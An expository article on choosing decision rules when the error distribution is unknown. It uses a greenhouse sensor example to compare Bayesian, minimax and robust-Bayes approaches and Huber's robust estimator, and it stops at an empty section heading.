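# Robust decision-making when the error distribution is unknown and no prior is specified

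## Choosing a rule when the distribution of errors is unknown

Robust decision-making is a field, shared between decision theory, statistics and control engineering, that deals with acting on information of unknown quality. Measurements, forecasts and the models behind them all contain errors. If someone knows the distribution of those errors (how often they are large, how often they are positive rather than negative), choosing an action is mostly calculation. Often nobody knows the distribution, and one can then try to assign probabilities to the candidates. The hard cases are those where nobody can defend those probabilities either.

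Suppose a controller keeps a greenhouse at a set temperature. Every few minutes, a sensor measures how far the air has drifted from the target, and the controller heats or cools to correct the drift. The sensor is faulty, but nobody knows how faulty. When it reads three degrees above the target, the controller should remove nearly all of the three degrees if the sensor is good, but if the sensor is bad, most of the reading may be noise and a full correction would chill the plants needlessly. Somebody has to decide in advance how much of each reading the controller will act on.

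A technician could test the sensor by hanging a better thermometer beside it for a week and tabulating the differences. This is worth doing, but the table would cover only one week in one season, and the sensor has to work after that. To infer anything about next month, the technician also needs some model of how the errors arise. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent make this point about data in general in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*.

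### The basic terms

A *decision rule* is a function that gives an action for every possible observation. For the greenhouse, it gives an amount of heating or cooling for each reading the sensor could show. The statistician Abraham Wald built his theory of decisions around such functions in the 1940s. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) recounts that he considered how to choose the whole function, rather than only which action to take once the data are in. Under this approach, one bad correction is no reason to change the rule, because even a sound rule will sometimes produce one when the sensor happens to be far off.

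What one compares instead is *expected loss*, the average loss of a rule under one given error distribution. Lower is better. In the greenhouse the loss could be the square of the deviation that remains after the correction, so that being two degrees off is four times as bad as being one degree off. A rule has a separate expected loss for each error distribution. Statisticians call the full list of them the rule's risk function, and most of the difficulty comes from having a list where one would like a single number. (Hansen and Sargent work with utility, where higher is better, but the structure is the same.)

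An *ambiguity set* is the unweighted collection of error distributions under which a rule is meant to work. A *prior* is a probability distribution over that collection, fixed before anyone sees the data. The designer can use the prior's weights to average each rule's expected losses into one number and rank all rules by it.

The greenhouse controller also uses *feedback*: its next action depends on what the sensor shows after the last one. Feedback reduces the harm from some mistakes. If the controller heats too little, part of the drift remains at the next reading, and the controller can try again to correct it. Feedback helps less when the sensor is at fault, because each new reading brings a new error and the controller acts on that too.

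### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Hansen and Sargent distinguish three kinds of not knowing, and the sensor can stand in for each.

*Risk* is the mildest form of uncertainty, in which the outcome is unknown but the odds are known. Suppose the manufacturer has tested thousands of identical sensors and its certificate accurately describes the distribution of their errors. The designer still doesn't know the error in the next reading, but can work out how well any rule will do on average.

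Under *ambiguity*, the designer has several models and does not know what weight to give each. Suppose the manufacturer made the sensors in three batches (good, middling and poor), each with an accurate certificate, and the designer's sensor has lost its label. She does not know what share of all sensors came from each batch, and the manufacturer kept no records. If she knew the shares, she would face plain risk.

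*Misspecification* means that the models themselves give wrong probabilities, in ways nobody has identified. Suppose an installer has mounted the sensor right above the heater. The sensor's error now grows with the heating, and none of the three certificates allows for that. VoxEU's *Acknowledging and pricing macroeconomic uncertainties*, by the same two economists, describes misspecification as a vast cloud of other models around each model under consideration. These other models have unknown forms and fit the available data nearly as well.

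In statistical terms, ambiguity is doubt about the prior, while misspecification is doubt about the likelihood, meaning the probabilities of the observations under a given model. Hansen and Sargent proposed a robust-control criterion in 2001 because they feared misspecified models, and other theorists later wrote down axioms to justify criteria of that kind. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), Hansen and Sargent argue that, if one takes the unknown "state" to be the parameter of a statistical model, those axioms express doubt about the prior rather than the fear of misspecification that motivated the criterion.

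The difference matters in practice because most formal work rules out misspecification from the start. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) trace this practice to Wald, who assumes that the correct model is among those the decision maker has listed. They think this assumption is often questionable. In one of their examples, a policy maker must set climate policy using several competing climate models. She may be unsure which to believe, and she also knows that they are all simplifications. Likewise, a rule that does well for all three batches of sensor may still do badly above the heater.

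The distinction between known and unknown odds long predates this literature. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where calculation or past statistics give the distribution of outcomes, and "uncertainty" for cases where they don't, usually because the situation is too unusual to group with others. But he conceded that the distinction makes no difference to how people act in a single decision, because they guess a probability and treat it like any other. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage fully axiomatised personal probability. Anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms chooses as if they had a probability for every event and maximised expected utility.

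Daniel Ellsberg's urn is the standard counterexample to the idea that people's choices always fit some set of probabilities. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most of the people Ellsberg asked would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that red is likelier than black, and the second implies the opposite, so no probabilities fit both.

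Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, found these choices deliberate and orderly, and reported that Savage was among those who stuck to them after thinking it over. This is evidence about how reflective people choose when the odds are vague, but it does not settle how they should choose, and a committed Bayesian can reply that they are making a mistake.

### The correction example

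Strip the greenhouse down to a single correction. The true deviation is x, with mean zero and variance 1. The sensor shows x + e, where the error e is independent of x and has mean zero and variance v. The controller corrects by k times the reading, so k is the fraction of the reading it acts on, and the designer has to choose k. After the correction the remaining deviation is

x − k(x + e) = (1 − k)x − ke.

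Square this and take the average. The cross term drops out, because x and e are independent with mean zero, and what is left is

expected loss = (1 − k)² + k²v.

The first part is drift that the controller has not removed, and the second is noise that it has added to the greenhouse by acting on errors. As k rises from 0 towards 1, the first part shrinks and the second grows.

Only the variance of the error appears in the formula, because the loss is squared and only proportional corrections are allowed. Two sensors with the same v therefore give the same expected loss for every k, even if one is always slightly wrong and the other is nearly perfect with an occasional wild reading. The shape of the distribution would also matter if the designer could tell the controller to ignore extreme readings. The set-up is a simple variant of the standard control problem that Hansen and Sargent use as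 an illustration, in which the next state is a linear function of the control plus a random shock and the loss is quadratic. Their loss also includes a penalty for the size of the control action, whereas heating adds nothing to the loss here.

If the designer knew v, she could set the slope of the expected loss, −2(1 − k) + 2kv, to zero. This gives k = 1/(1 + v) and a loss of v/(1 + v). If the good, middling and poor batches have v = 0.25, 1 and 4, the best values of k are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and the losses are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A worse sensor therefore leads to a larger loss in the greenhouse even with the best k.

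She doesn't know v, however, and one k has to serve whichever batch the sensor came from. These are the expected losses for a few choices:

| Fraction k | v = 0.25 | v = 1 | v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (do nothing) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 2.60 |
| 1 (correct in full) | 0.25 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

If a designer assumes the good batch but gets the poor one (k = 0.8, v = 4), the loss is 0.04 + 2.56 = 2.6, compared with 1 for leaving the controller switched off. In general, a correction beats doing nothing only if k is below 2/(1 + v). For k = 0.8, that means v must be below 1.5, so a sensor only somewhat worse than the middling batch is enough to make the controller harmful.

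The designer fixes k before the first reading. She could do better with a long log of readings, because their variance is 1 + v, which would be 1.25, 2 or 5 depending on the batch. But the log helps only while the sensor keeps behaving as it did when the log was recorded.

### Why no choice of k is best for all three

Some rules are easy to discard because another rule *dominates* them, meaning that the other rule is at least as good under every distribution in the set and strictly better under at least one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that nobody in the field defends dominated rules. In the correction example, doing nothing does worse than k = 0.2 in every column of the table, and correcting in full does worse than k = 0.8 in every column. Dominance rules out every k below 0.2 and every k above 0.8.

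This example also shows that uncertainty alone doesn't justify doing nothing, though Hansen and Sargent complain that policy makers sometimes treat it as a reason for passivity. The designer's uncertainty about the sensor spans a factor of 16 in the variance, yet a small correction does better than switching the controller off, whichever batch she has.

Dominance cannot rank any two values between 0.2 and 0.8. The larger one has the lower loss if the sensor is from the good batch, because it is closer to 0.8, and the smaller one has the lower loss if the sensor is from the poor batch, because it is closer to 0.2. The same thing happens in general when no prior is specified. An earlier version of the chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* describes the resulting ranking as only partial, with many rules that cannot be compared. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*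 describes choosing among the undominated actions as the fundamentally hard part of decision making under uncertainty.

More arithmetic won't help, because the table is already correct and complete. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues handle the gap by giving their decision maker two rankings. One records her actual judgments about the options and may leave many pairs unranked. The other governs her choices and must rank every pair, because she has to choose. Similarly, the greenhouse designer may have no opinion on whether 0.3 is better than 0.6, but she must still give the controller a number.

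To choose a rule, the decision-maker has to say how to weigh the columns against each other. Hansen and Sargent observe that attending only to the best guess means ignoring bad outcomes worth considering, while attending only to the bad outcomes can produce extreme policies that do poorly in ordinary times. Six ways of weighing the columns are in wide use.

On the Bayesian view, the designer puts weights on the three variances anyway and picks the k with the lowest weighted average loss. On the worst-case view, she picks the k whose largest loss over the ambiguity set is smallest. On the control-engineering view, she uses no error distribution and designs a feedback loop that cannot amplify any disturbance beyond a fixed factor. On the penalty view, she keeps one distribution as a reference model and guards against others, but less the further they lie from it. On the regret view, she compares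 each k with the best k for each variance and tries to keep the largest shortfall small. On the satisficing view, she sets a maximum acceptable loss and accepts any k that stays within it under all three variances.

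## The Bayesian view: assign a prior and test it

A Bayesian designer assigns a weight to each of the three columns of the loss table, even if the weights are little better than guesses. If she has no reason to think one batch is more common than another, she might give each a weight of one third.

In the correction example, the expected loss, (1 − k)² + k²v, is linear in v, so averaging it over a prior only replaces v with its mean. Equal weights on the three batches give a mean variance of (0.25 + 1 + 4)/3 = 1.75, and the best fraction is k = 1/(1 + 1.75) = 0.364. The expected losses are then 0.438 for the good batch, 0.537 for the middling one and 0.934 for the poor one. All three are below 1, the loss with the controller switched off, so this controller does better than no correction whichever batch the sensor came from.

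The average of the three losses is 0.636. If the designer could learn the batch before choosing k, the average would fall to 0.5. With these weights, identifying the batch would therefore reduce the average loss by 0.136 per correction, and she can use that figure to decide how much sensor testing is worthwhile.

### Savage's theorem

Savage argues for doing this, even for someone who knows nothing about the batches, by deriving her probabilities from her choices. He requires that she can rank any two options and that her rankings contain no cycles. His *sure-thing principle* also requires that if two options have the same outcome in some event, that outcome doesn't affect which one she prefers. Other axioms rule out preferences such as betting on red over black for a small prize but on black over red for a large one.

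Anyone who satisfies all the axioms acts as if she were maximising expected utility, even if she has no probabilities in mind. An observer could work out the probabilities from her choices. For the greenhouse, she would rank every k by a weighted average of its expected losses.

The people who made Ellsberg's choices violated the sure-thing principle. A yellow ball pays nothing on either of the first two bets and pays on both of the second two, so it should not affect either preference. Yet their preferences reversed. In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty*, a 2001 paper on monetary policy, Sims warns that people who choose by the worst case can end up accepting a Dutch book, a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

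Bets on Ellsberg's urn can produce a sure loss. Suppose someone holds one ticket that pays £1 on black and another that pays £1 on red or yellow. Together, the tickets pay exactly £1 whichever ball is drawn. She prefers red to black, so she pays a penny to swap the first ticket for one on red. She also prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", so she pays another penny to swap the second. Her new tickets also pay exactly £1 together, so she is two pence poorer. This works only if she judges each swap on its own, because if she considered both tickets together, she would see that the swaps gain her nothing.

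### Admissible rules and the priors behind them

Another argument for priors does not depend on Savage's axioms. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it. With finitely many models, a Bayes rule (one that minimises the weighted average loss) is admissible if every model has positive weight.

To prove this, suppose another rule dominated the Bayes rule. Its expected loss would be no higher under any model and strictly lower under at least one. Since that model has positive weight, the other rule would have a lower weighted average loss, which contradicts the fact that the Bayes rule minimizes that average. Hansen and Sargent give this proof in terms of utility. They also show that a Bayes rule is admissible whenever it is the only rule that minimizes the weighted average loss, even if some weights are zero.

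Conversely, Wald (1947) showed in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* that, under fairly weak conditions, for every rule that is not Bayes for any prior, there is a Bayes rule that does at least as well under every model. Results of this kind are called *complete class theorems*. They imply that a designer who refuses to name a prior loses nothing by considering only rules that are Bayes for some prior.

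*Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026) explains this geometrically. With two models, each rule is a point whose coordinates are its expected losses under the two models. The designer can reach any point on the line between two rules by tossing a weighted coin to choose between them, so the points form a convex region. Admissible rules lie on its lower-left edge. At any point on that edge, a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it. For some pair of weights, all points on this line have the same weighted sum of losses, and no rule has a lower sum. These weights, scaled to add up to 1, are the prior for which the rule at that point is a Bayes rule.

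The same is true of the correction example. Any prior over the three batches gives a mean variance between 0.25 and 4, so the Bayes choices of k run from 0.8 down to 0.2, the same range that remained after ruling out dominated choices. Different priors can lead to the same k. A designer who is sure she has the middling batch picks 0.5, and so does one who assigns 80% probability to the good batch and 20% to the poor batch.

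For finitely many models with finite losses, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule. With infinitely many models, the theorems need further conditions, surveyed in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016). In one standard extension, the models and the actions each form a closed, bounded set, the probability densities vary continuously with the data and the model, the loss varies continuously with the action, and every rule's expected loss varies continuously with the model. The Bayes rules then form a complete class, so every admissible rule is among them.

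Admissible rules need not be Bayes rules when the unknown quantity can be any real number. For example, the sample average is an admissible estimate of the mean of a normal distribution under squared error, but it is not the Bayes rule for any prior. It is the limit of the Bayes rules for wider and wider priors. Another theorem shows that every admissible rule is a limit of Bayes rules if the loss is strictly convex in the action and grows without bound, and every model gives every observation a positive density. However, a limit of Bayes rules need not be admissible, as Charles Stein showed for estimating several normal means at once.

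### The prior implied by a two-model test

Hansen and Sargent work out the prior implied by a decision rule in a small example. A decision maker sees data and must say which of two models produced them. She receives u₁ for correctly choosing model 1, u₂ for correctly choosing model 2, and nothing for a mistake. Her rule is to choose model 1 if the log of the likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the data are under model 1 than under model 2) is at least a threshold r.

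A Bayesian with prior probabilities p₁ and p₂ compares p₁u₁ times the first likelihood with p₂u₂ times the second. This is a threshold rule with

r = log(u₂/u₁) + log(p₂/p₁).

One can also run the equation backwards. Given any threshold, the prior that would justify it is

p₁ = 1/(1 + eʳu₁/u₂).

As r varies, the expected payoffs under the two models trace a curve, and the slope at each point gives the ratio of the two prior probabilities. In Hansen and Sargent's example, both payoffs start at 1. At the point where the rule recognises model 1 90% of the time, the implied prior is 0.68 on model 1 and 0.32 on model 2. If u₂ falls to a half and the decision maker keeps the same threshold, the implied prior becomes 0.51 and 0.49. She is taking as much care over model 2 for half the payoff, so she must think it more likely than before.

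Suppose she follows the worst-case rule, which maximises the smaller of the two expected payoffs. In this example, she chooses the threshold where the two are equal. When both payoffs are 1, the implied prior is 0.5 on each model. When u₂ is a half, the implied prior is 0.22 on model 1 and 0.78 on model 2, although she has learned nothing about either model.

The new rule is also rather odd, because she now fails to recognise model 1 more than half the time when it is true. Her expected payoff under model 2 can't exceed a half, so equalising the two payoffs pushes her payoff under model 1 below a half too. A Bayesian who thought the models equally likely would move the threshold the other way, because mistakes about model 2 now reduce the payoff by less.

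The main Bayesian objection to rules that claim to do without a prior is that the decision maker acts as if she had one anyway. This implied prior changes with the payoffs, even though payoffs are no evidence about which model is true. Sims argues that people who never write down a prior may not notice that their procedure implies one they would firmly reject. He accepts worst-case calculations as a shortcut for generating priors to consider, but wants decision makers to check the results against what they believe.

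Kuzmics (2017) shows in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* that someone who follows Wald's approach always chooses as if she maximised subjective expected utility, even when she uses the minimax rule. This partly defends the worst-case chooser, because her choices within a single decision problem, considered as a whole, can't show that she is incoherent. Her implied beliefs look strange only when one compares problems with different payoffs. Hansen and Sargent reply that worst-case probabilities are a device for achieving robustness, not anyone's confident beliefs. This describes the method fairly, but the worst-case chooser still has to explain why she acts on a probability of 0.78 that she doesn't hold.

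Sims also objects that the robust monetary analyses he reviews guard against errors in the coefficients of a simplified model but take for granted the answers to bigger questions, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run. An explicit prior does not fix this by itself, since a Bayesian can leave out those questions too.

### Testing the prior

Because the prior is partly a guess, a careful Bayesian varies it and checks how the decision changes. Suppose the greenhouse designer thinks the poor batch could have any weight from 0.1 to 0.6, with the rest split equally between the other two. The best k then ranges from 0.51 down to 0.27. If she keeps k = 0.364 throughout, her average loss is at most about 0.04 above the lowest possible, so she doesn't need to know the exact weights.

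This reassurance depends on the list of variances stopping at 4. If a sensor with v = 1000 gets 1% of the weight and the other 99% stays equally split, the best k drops from 0.364 to 0.08. In *Stable Decision Problems*, Kadane and Chuang (1976) call a problem stable if small errors in the prior or the loss function can't lead to a substantially worse decision. They prove that estimating a quantity that can be any real number, under squared error, is unstable for every prior with finite variance.

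Suppose a fraction 1/n of the prior's weight is moved to the value n. For large n the prior hardly changes, but its mean and the best estimate both shift by about 1. Someone who keeps the old estimate therefore incurs an extra loss close to 1, however small the fraction. If the quantity must lie within a bounded range, a small change in the prior adds only a small loss. The designer should therefore spend less time on the relative shares of the three batches and more on how bad a sensor could be.

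*Robust Bayes* makes this kind of testing part of the choice of rule. The decision maker considers a class of priors instead of just one, and looks for a rule that does well under all of them. Under the conditions of a minimax theorem, such a rule is the Bayes rule for the worst prior in the class. Hansen and Sargent credit the statistician I. J. Good with suggesting in 1952 that one should then judge whether this worst prior is believable.

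In the same year, Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann proposed minimising the average loss under a favoured prior while capping the expected loss under any model. Koenker and Gu (2026), in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*, explain that this amounts to trusting the favoured prior with probability 1 − ε and letting an opponent choose any prior for the remaining ε. James Berger, whose 1985 textbook discusses robust Bayes, thought such rules very difficult to find and messy to use, but Koenker and Gu find them manageable with modern optimisation software.

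One of their examples estimates a number from a single reading with normal noise of variance 1, using a favoured prior that allows only the values −2 and 2. The ordinary Bayes estimate always lies between those values, so the loss is enormous if the true number is 50, and it has no upper limit. With ε = 0.2, the worst expected loss of the modified rule is about 1.67. Reporting the reading itself would give an expected loss of 1 whatever the true number is.

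The greenhouse designer can do the same. If she trusts her equal weights 80% and assigns the other 20% to the poor batch, the mean variance rises to 2.2 and k falls to 0.3125. This seems worthwhile, because her loss with a poor sensor drops from 0.934 to 0.863, while her average loss under equal weights rises by only 0.007.

Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Duality and Policy Evaluation in Distributionally Robust Bayesian Diffusion Control*, apply the idea to systems that someone controls continuously. In the usual robust formulation, an imaginary opponent can change the probabilities at every moment, which they say makes the policies very pessimistic. In their version, the opponent can change only the prior, once, at the start, and must keep it within a fixed relative entropy of the original. In the greenhouse, the opponent could make a poor sensor more likely, but it couldn't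 swap the sensor between readings, so the readings would gradually reveal its choice.

This formulation is harder to compute than the usual one because it does not allow dynamic programming, which solves a long problem backwards one step at a time. Blanchet and colleagues show that, for a fixed policy, finding the worst prior reduces to a search over one number, which they carry out by simulation. They report less pessimistic policies in a synthetic control problem and in portfolio selection with real data. However, the opponent cannot change the system's dynamics once the parameter is fixed, so the method protects against a bad prior but not a misspecified model.

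### When nobody can write the prior down

A common objection is that nobody can write down a prior over every possible error distribution. Savage saw some merit in it. In a 1957 letter to Karl Popper, which Hansen and Sargent quote, he said he would adopt a good mathematical model of vagueness and indecision if he knew of one, but despaired of finding one.

Often, though, a decision requires much less than a full prior. The greenhouse designer needs only the mean variance, whatever the shapes of the error distributions. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2026) describes the general version. Someone who judges options by expected loss can average all the models into a single predictive distribution and use that alone. This fails for other criteria, such as expected shortfall, which is the average loss over a chosen worst fraction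 of outcomes and which banks use to measure market risk. Even under expected loss, somebody still has to supply the mean variance, and extreme cases can dominate it.

The more serious objection is that learning can make things worse when every model is wrong. Suppose the sensor has come loose and its readings are pure noise with variance 1.25, unrelated to the greenhouse air. The good batch predicts readings with the same variance. As the log grows, a Bayesian with only the three batches in her prior becomes increasingly certain she has a good sensor, and she raises k from 0.364 towards 0.8. Her actual loss is 1 + 1.25k², so it rises from 1.17 towards 1.80. If she had ignored the data, her loss would have stayed at 1.17, and if she had switched the controller off, it would have been 1.

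A Bayesian can reply that she should have included a loose sensor among the models. Suppose she does, and uses the log to rule out everything except a good sensor and a loose one. If the sensor is loose with probability q, the best fraction is k = 0.8(1 − q), which is 0.4 when the two are equally likely. This is sensible, but it works only if she thought of the fault beforehand. Because both sensors produce readings with the same variance, she can't learn more about q by logging their spread for longer.

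*Estimation Under Ambiguity* recommends testing only the part of the prior that data cannot revise. Varying the rest too could make the worst case a prior that fits the data very badly. For the greenhouse, the designer would vary q and leave out the poor batch, already ruled out by the log. If q could be anything from 0 to 1, then k could be anything from 0.8 to 0, and the designer should check whether the sensor is loose.

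## The worst-case view: a guarantee over a set of distributions

A designer who can't defend any weights on the three batches can still ask how badly each k could turn out. Under Wald's *minimax* criterion, the designer chooses the rule whose largest expected loss over the ambiguity set is smallest. Wald thought this generally reasonable for an experimenter who has no prior or doesn't know it.

In the correction example, v enters the loss only through the term k²v, so a noisier sensor increases the loss for every k above zero, and the worst case is the poor batch, v = 4. The designer therefore minimises (1 − k)² + 4k², which gives k = 0.2 and expected losses of 0.65, 0.68 and 0.80 for the three batches.

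She has a guarantee that her expected loss won't exceed 0.80, and no other k gives her one as low. The guarantee extends beyond the three batches to every error distribution with mean zero and variance at most 4, as long as the errors are independent of the drift. Compared with the Bayesian who weighted the batches equally and chose k = 0.364, she has an expected loss that is 0.134 lower if the sensor is poor and 0.212 higher if it is good.

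The drawback is that k depends only on the noisiest sensor on the list. If she adds a sensor with v = 1000, k falls to about 0.001 and the controller is effectively off, whereas the Bayesian who gave that sensor 1% of the weight still chose 0.08. Most of the judgement in this approach therefore goes into choosing the set.

### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

Savage derived expected utility from axioms about choice. Gilboa and Schmeidler did the same for worst-case choice in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper published in a journal in 1989.

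They start from another of Ellsberg's examples, with two urns of 100 black and red balls. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, and the mix in urn B is unknown. People are typically indifferent between betting on black and betting on red within either urn, but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B. No single probability distribution fits these preferences, because black and red would each need a probability below a half in urn B, and the two must add up to one.

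Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that the chooser knows too little about urn B to form a single prior, so she considers a set of priors and values each bet by its lowest expected utility across the set. Suppose the prize is $100, she values money in proportion to its amount, and she thinks the chance of black in urn B could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. A bet on either colour is then worth $30 to her in urn B and $50 in urn A.

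Most of their axioms are standard. For example, the chooser must rank all options without cycles, as in Savage, and never prefers an option that is worse in every state. They change the *independence axiom*, which plays the same role in their framework as Savage's sure-thing principle. Suppose she prefers f to g. Under full independence, she must also prefer a lottery between f and any third option h to the same lottery with g in place of f.

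*Certainty independence* requires this only if h is constant, that is, gives the same result in every state. Mixing the same fixed sum of money into two uncertain bets, for instance, must not change how she ranks them. Gilboa and Schmeidler find this weaker condition easier to accept than full independence, because people can picture a mixture with a constant more easily and are less likely to reverse their preferences.

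*Uncertainty aversion* is the other new requirement. If she is indifferent between f and g, she must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Suppose she tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or red in urn B. The coin is a hedge because she wins with probability one half however many black balls there are, so the mixture is worth $50 to her, while each bet alone is worth $30. Full independence would rule out this preference, because her indifference between black and red would require her to be indifferent between the coin toss and a plain bet on red. Certainty independence allows it because it applies only to mixtures with constants, which can't hedge anything.

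Whether the coin works as a hedge depends on how she thinks about it. Gilboa and Schmeidler mix options state by state, so she has an even chance of winning whichever ball is drawn. If she instead imagines the coin landing first, she is left with an ordinary bet on one colour, worth $30, and may see no gain from flipping it.

They prove that a chooser satisfies the axioms exactly when, for some utility function and some closed, convex set of probability distributions, valuing each option at its lowest expected utility over the set reproduces her rankings. Unless she is indifferent between all options, her preferences determine the set uniquely. In the proof, they find for each option a distribution under which that option's expected utility equals its value and no other option's expected utility is below its own value. They build the set from these distributions, so the distribution found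 for each option is a worst case for that option.

One can read the set as a group of priors that replaces the single Bayesian prior. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that if it is instead the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, the axioms lead to Wald's criterion. But the theorem doesn't help the greenhouse designer decide which sensors to guard against, because it recovers the set from preferences she already has. If she has no view on whether 0.3 is better than 0.6, she lacks the preferences needed to recover it.

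### The game against nature

Wald's criterion has the form of a zero-sum game. The designer picks a rule, and an imaginary opponent called nature picks an error distribution and gains whatever the designer loses. In the minimax problem, the designer moves first and nature responds with the distribution that maximizes her loss.

If the order is reversed, nature first commits to a prior over the distributions, and the designer sees it and replies with the Bayes rule for that prior. Moving second can't hurt her, so her loss is never higher than in the original order. A *minimax theorem* gives conditions under which the two losses are equal.

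Maurice Sion's version of the minimax theorem applies when both players choose from convex sets, at least one of which is compact, and the loss is continuous, convex in the designer's choice and concave in nature's. A set is convex if any mixture of two allowed choices is also allowed. For finite lists of numbers, compact means closed and bounded. The concavity condition usually holds automatically because expected loss is linear in the probabilities nature chooses.

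The correction example meets all the conditions if v can take any value from 0.25 to 4. When nature moves first, the designer's best reply has a loss of v/(1 + v). This rises with v, so nature picks v = 4 and the loss is 0.80, the same as when the designer moves first.

Without convexity, the order of play can matter. Suppose the designer must name the batch, good or poor, and loses 1 if she is wrong. Whichever answer she commits to, nature can make it wrong, so her worst loss is 1. If nature must commit first, its best choice is even odds, and she loses only a half on average. She can close the gap by tossing a coin for her answer, because allowing random answers makes her set of rules convex. Hansen and Sargent cite a 1952 theorem by Ky Fan that needs less than full concavity, but warn that one can't always justify exchanging the order of play.

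When the two losses are equal and some prior maximises the lowest expected loss the decision-maker can achieve, that prior is the *least favourable prior*, and the minimax rule is a Bayes rule for it. In the correction example, this prior puts all its weight on the poor batch.

A practical way to find a minimax rule is therefore to guess a prior, work out its Bayes rule, and check whether any distribution gives that rule a larger expected loss than its average under the prior. If none does, the rule is minimax, because any other rule has at least as high an average under that prior and so at least as high a maximum. For k = 0.2, the average is 0.80 and the other two losses are 0.65 and 0.68, so the rule passes this check.

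The same check covers rules that aren't proportional to the reading. Suppose the drift is normally distributed. If the sensor's errors are also normal with variance 4, the best correction of any form is 0.2 times the reading, and its loss is 0.80. Its loss is at most 0.80 under any other error distribution with variance up to 4, so it is minimax among all rules, including those that ignore extreme readings.

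### Whether the least favourable prior is a belief

The designer who picks 0.2 acts as if she were certain that the sensor is from the poor batch, so a Bayesian could object that she has a belief after all. Hansen and Sargent reply that such a prior is only a device for finding a robust rule, which fits this case well. She chose 0.2 because it caps the loss at 0.80, and she could have found it without any prior by plotting the largest loss against k.

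The difference shows in side bets, such as a ticket that pays £1 if the sensor is from the poor batch. If she were certain that it was, she would pay nearly £1 for the ticket. As a worst-case chooser who rules out no weighting of the batches, she would pay nothing, because the worst case for this ticket is that the sensor is good. She would also pay nothing for a ticket that pays £1 if the sensor is *not* from the poor batch, and no single belief about the sensor explains both refusals.

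The charge has more force for testing. If a test could identify the batch before the designer sets k, a Bayesian with equal weights would accept up to 0.136 of added loss per correction to use it. The worst-case designer's largest loss is 0.80 with or without the test, since the test may reveal a poor sensor. She would accept a test that added no loss, because it would lower her loss for the other two batches, but her criterion gives her no reason to accept any added loss for it, just as if she already believed the sensor was poor.

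### Huber's estimator

Nature's best move is less obvious in a problem that the statistician Peter Huber solved in 1964, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*. Suppose the technician hangs a better thermometer beside the sensor to estimate its constant offset. Each difference between the two instruments is the offset plus an error. Most errors are normal with standard deviation 1, but a fraction ε of them come from some other source, such as a loose wire. The error distribution is then

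F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution and H can be any symmetric distribution. Huber's ambiguity set contains every F of this form for a given ε.

With no contamination, the average of the differences is the best estimate. But if 5% of the errors have a standard deviation of 10, the variance of the average rises almost sixfold, to 5.95/n for n readings, and an H with a larger variance can raise it without limit.

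Huber looked at estimates T that solve Σψ(xᵢ − T) = 0. The *score function* ψ controls how strongly each observation pulls on the estimate, and ψ(x) = x gives the ordinary average. With many readings, the variance of T is about V/n, where

V = ∫ψ² dF / (∫ψ′ dF)².

The aim is to find the ψ that minimizes the largest V over the set. Suppose nature chooses F first and the statistician knows F. Her lowest possible V is then 1 divided by the Fisher information of F, which measures how precisely observations from F locate the offset. The worst F for her is therefore the one in the set with the least Fisher information.

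One might expect nature to choose enormous errors. But enormous errors are easy to spot and discount, so they do little damage to someone who knows to expect them. The least favourable density is normal in the middle, with exponential tails:

f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(x) if |x| ≤ c,

f₀(x) = (1 − ε)φ(c)e^(−c(|x| − c)) if |x| > c,

where φ is the standard normal density. The two pieces must integrate to 1, so c has to satisfy

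2φ(c)/c − 2Φ(−c) = ε/(1 − ε).

For 5% contamination, c is about 1.40. All the contaminating errors lie beyond 1.40 standard deviations, and they are most common around 2.5, where they could easily be mistaken for large normal errors.

The statistician's best reply is the maximum likelihood estimate for f₀. Its score, −f₀′/f₀, is called the *clipped score* because it equals x between −c and c, and stays at −c below that range and c above it. Suppose the technician records differences of 0.2, −0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 12. Their average is 2.6. With the clipped score and c = 1.40, the last difference contributes only 1.40, and the estimate is 0.6, the same as it would be if the last difference were 120.

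To confirm that this is the minimax choice, we first hold the clipped score fixed and vary H. Contamination adds at most εc² to the numerator, and it adds nothing to the denominator if it all lies beyond c. Any H entirely outside ±1.40 therefore gives the largest possible V, which is 1.26. Moving an error from 3 to 3 million leaves V unchanged. The exponential tails are needed for the other half of the argument, because the clipped score is the best choice when the errors have those tails.

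When 5% of the errors have a standard deviation of 10, V is 1.23, compared with 5.95 for the average. With no contamination, V is 1.05 instead of 1. This is very good protection for a small increase in V, but the contamination must be symmetric, the technician must know the spread of the ordinary errors, and there must be enough readings for the large-sample formula to hold. A loose wire that only pushes the readings up would bias the estimate, and V doesn't measure bias.

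### Feedback when an adversary chooses the noise

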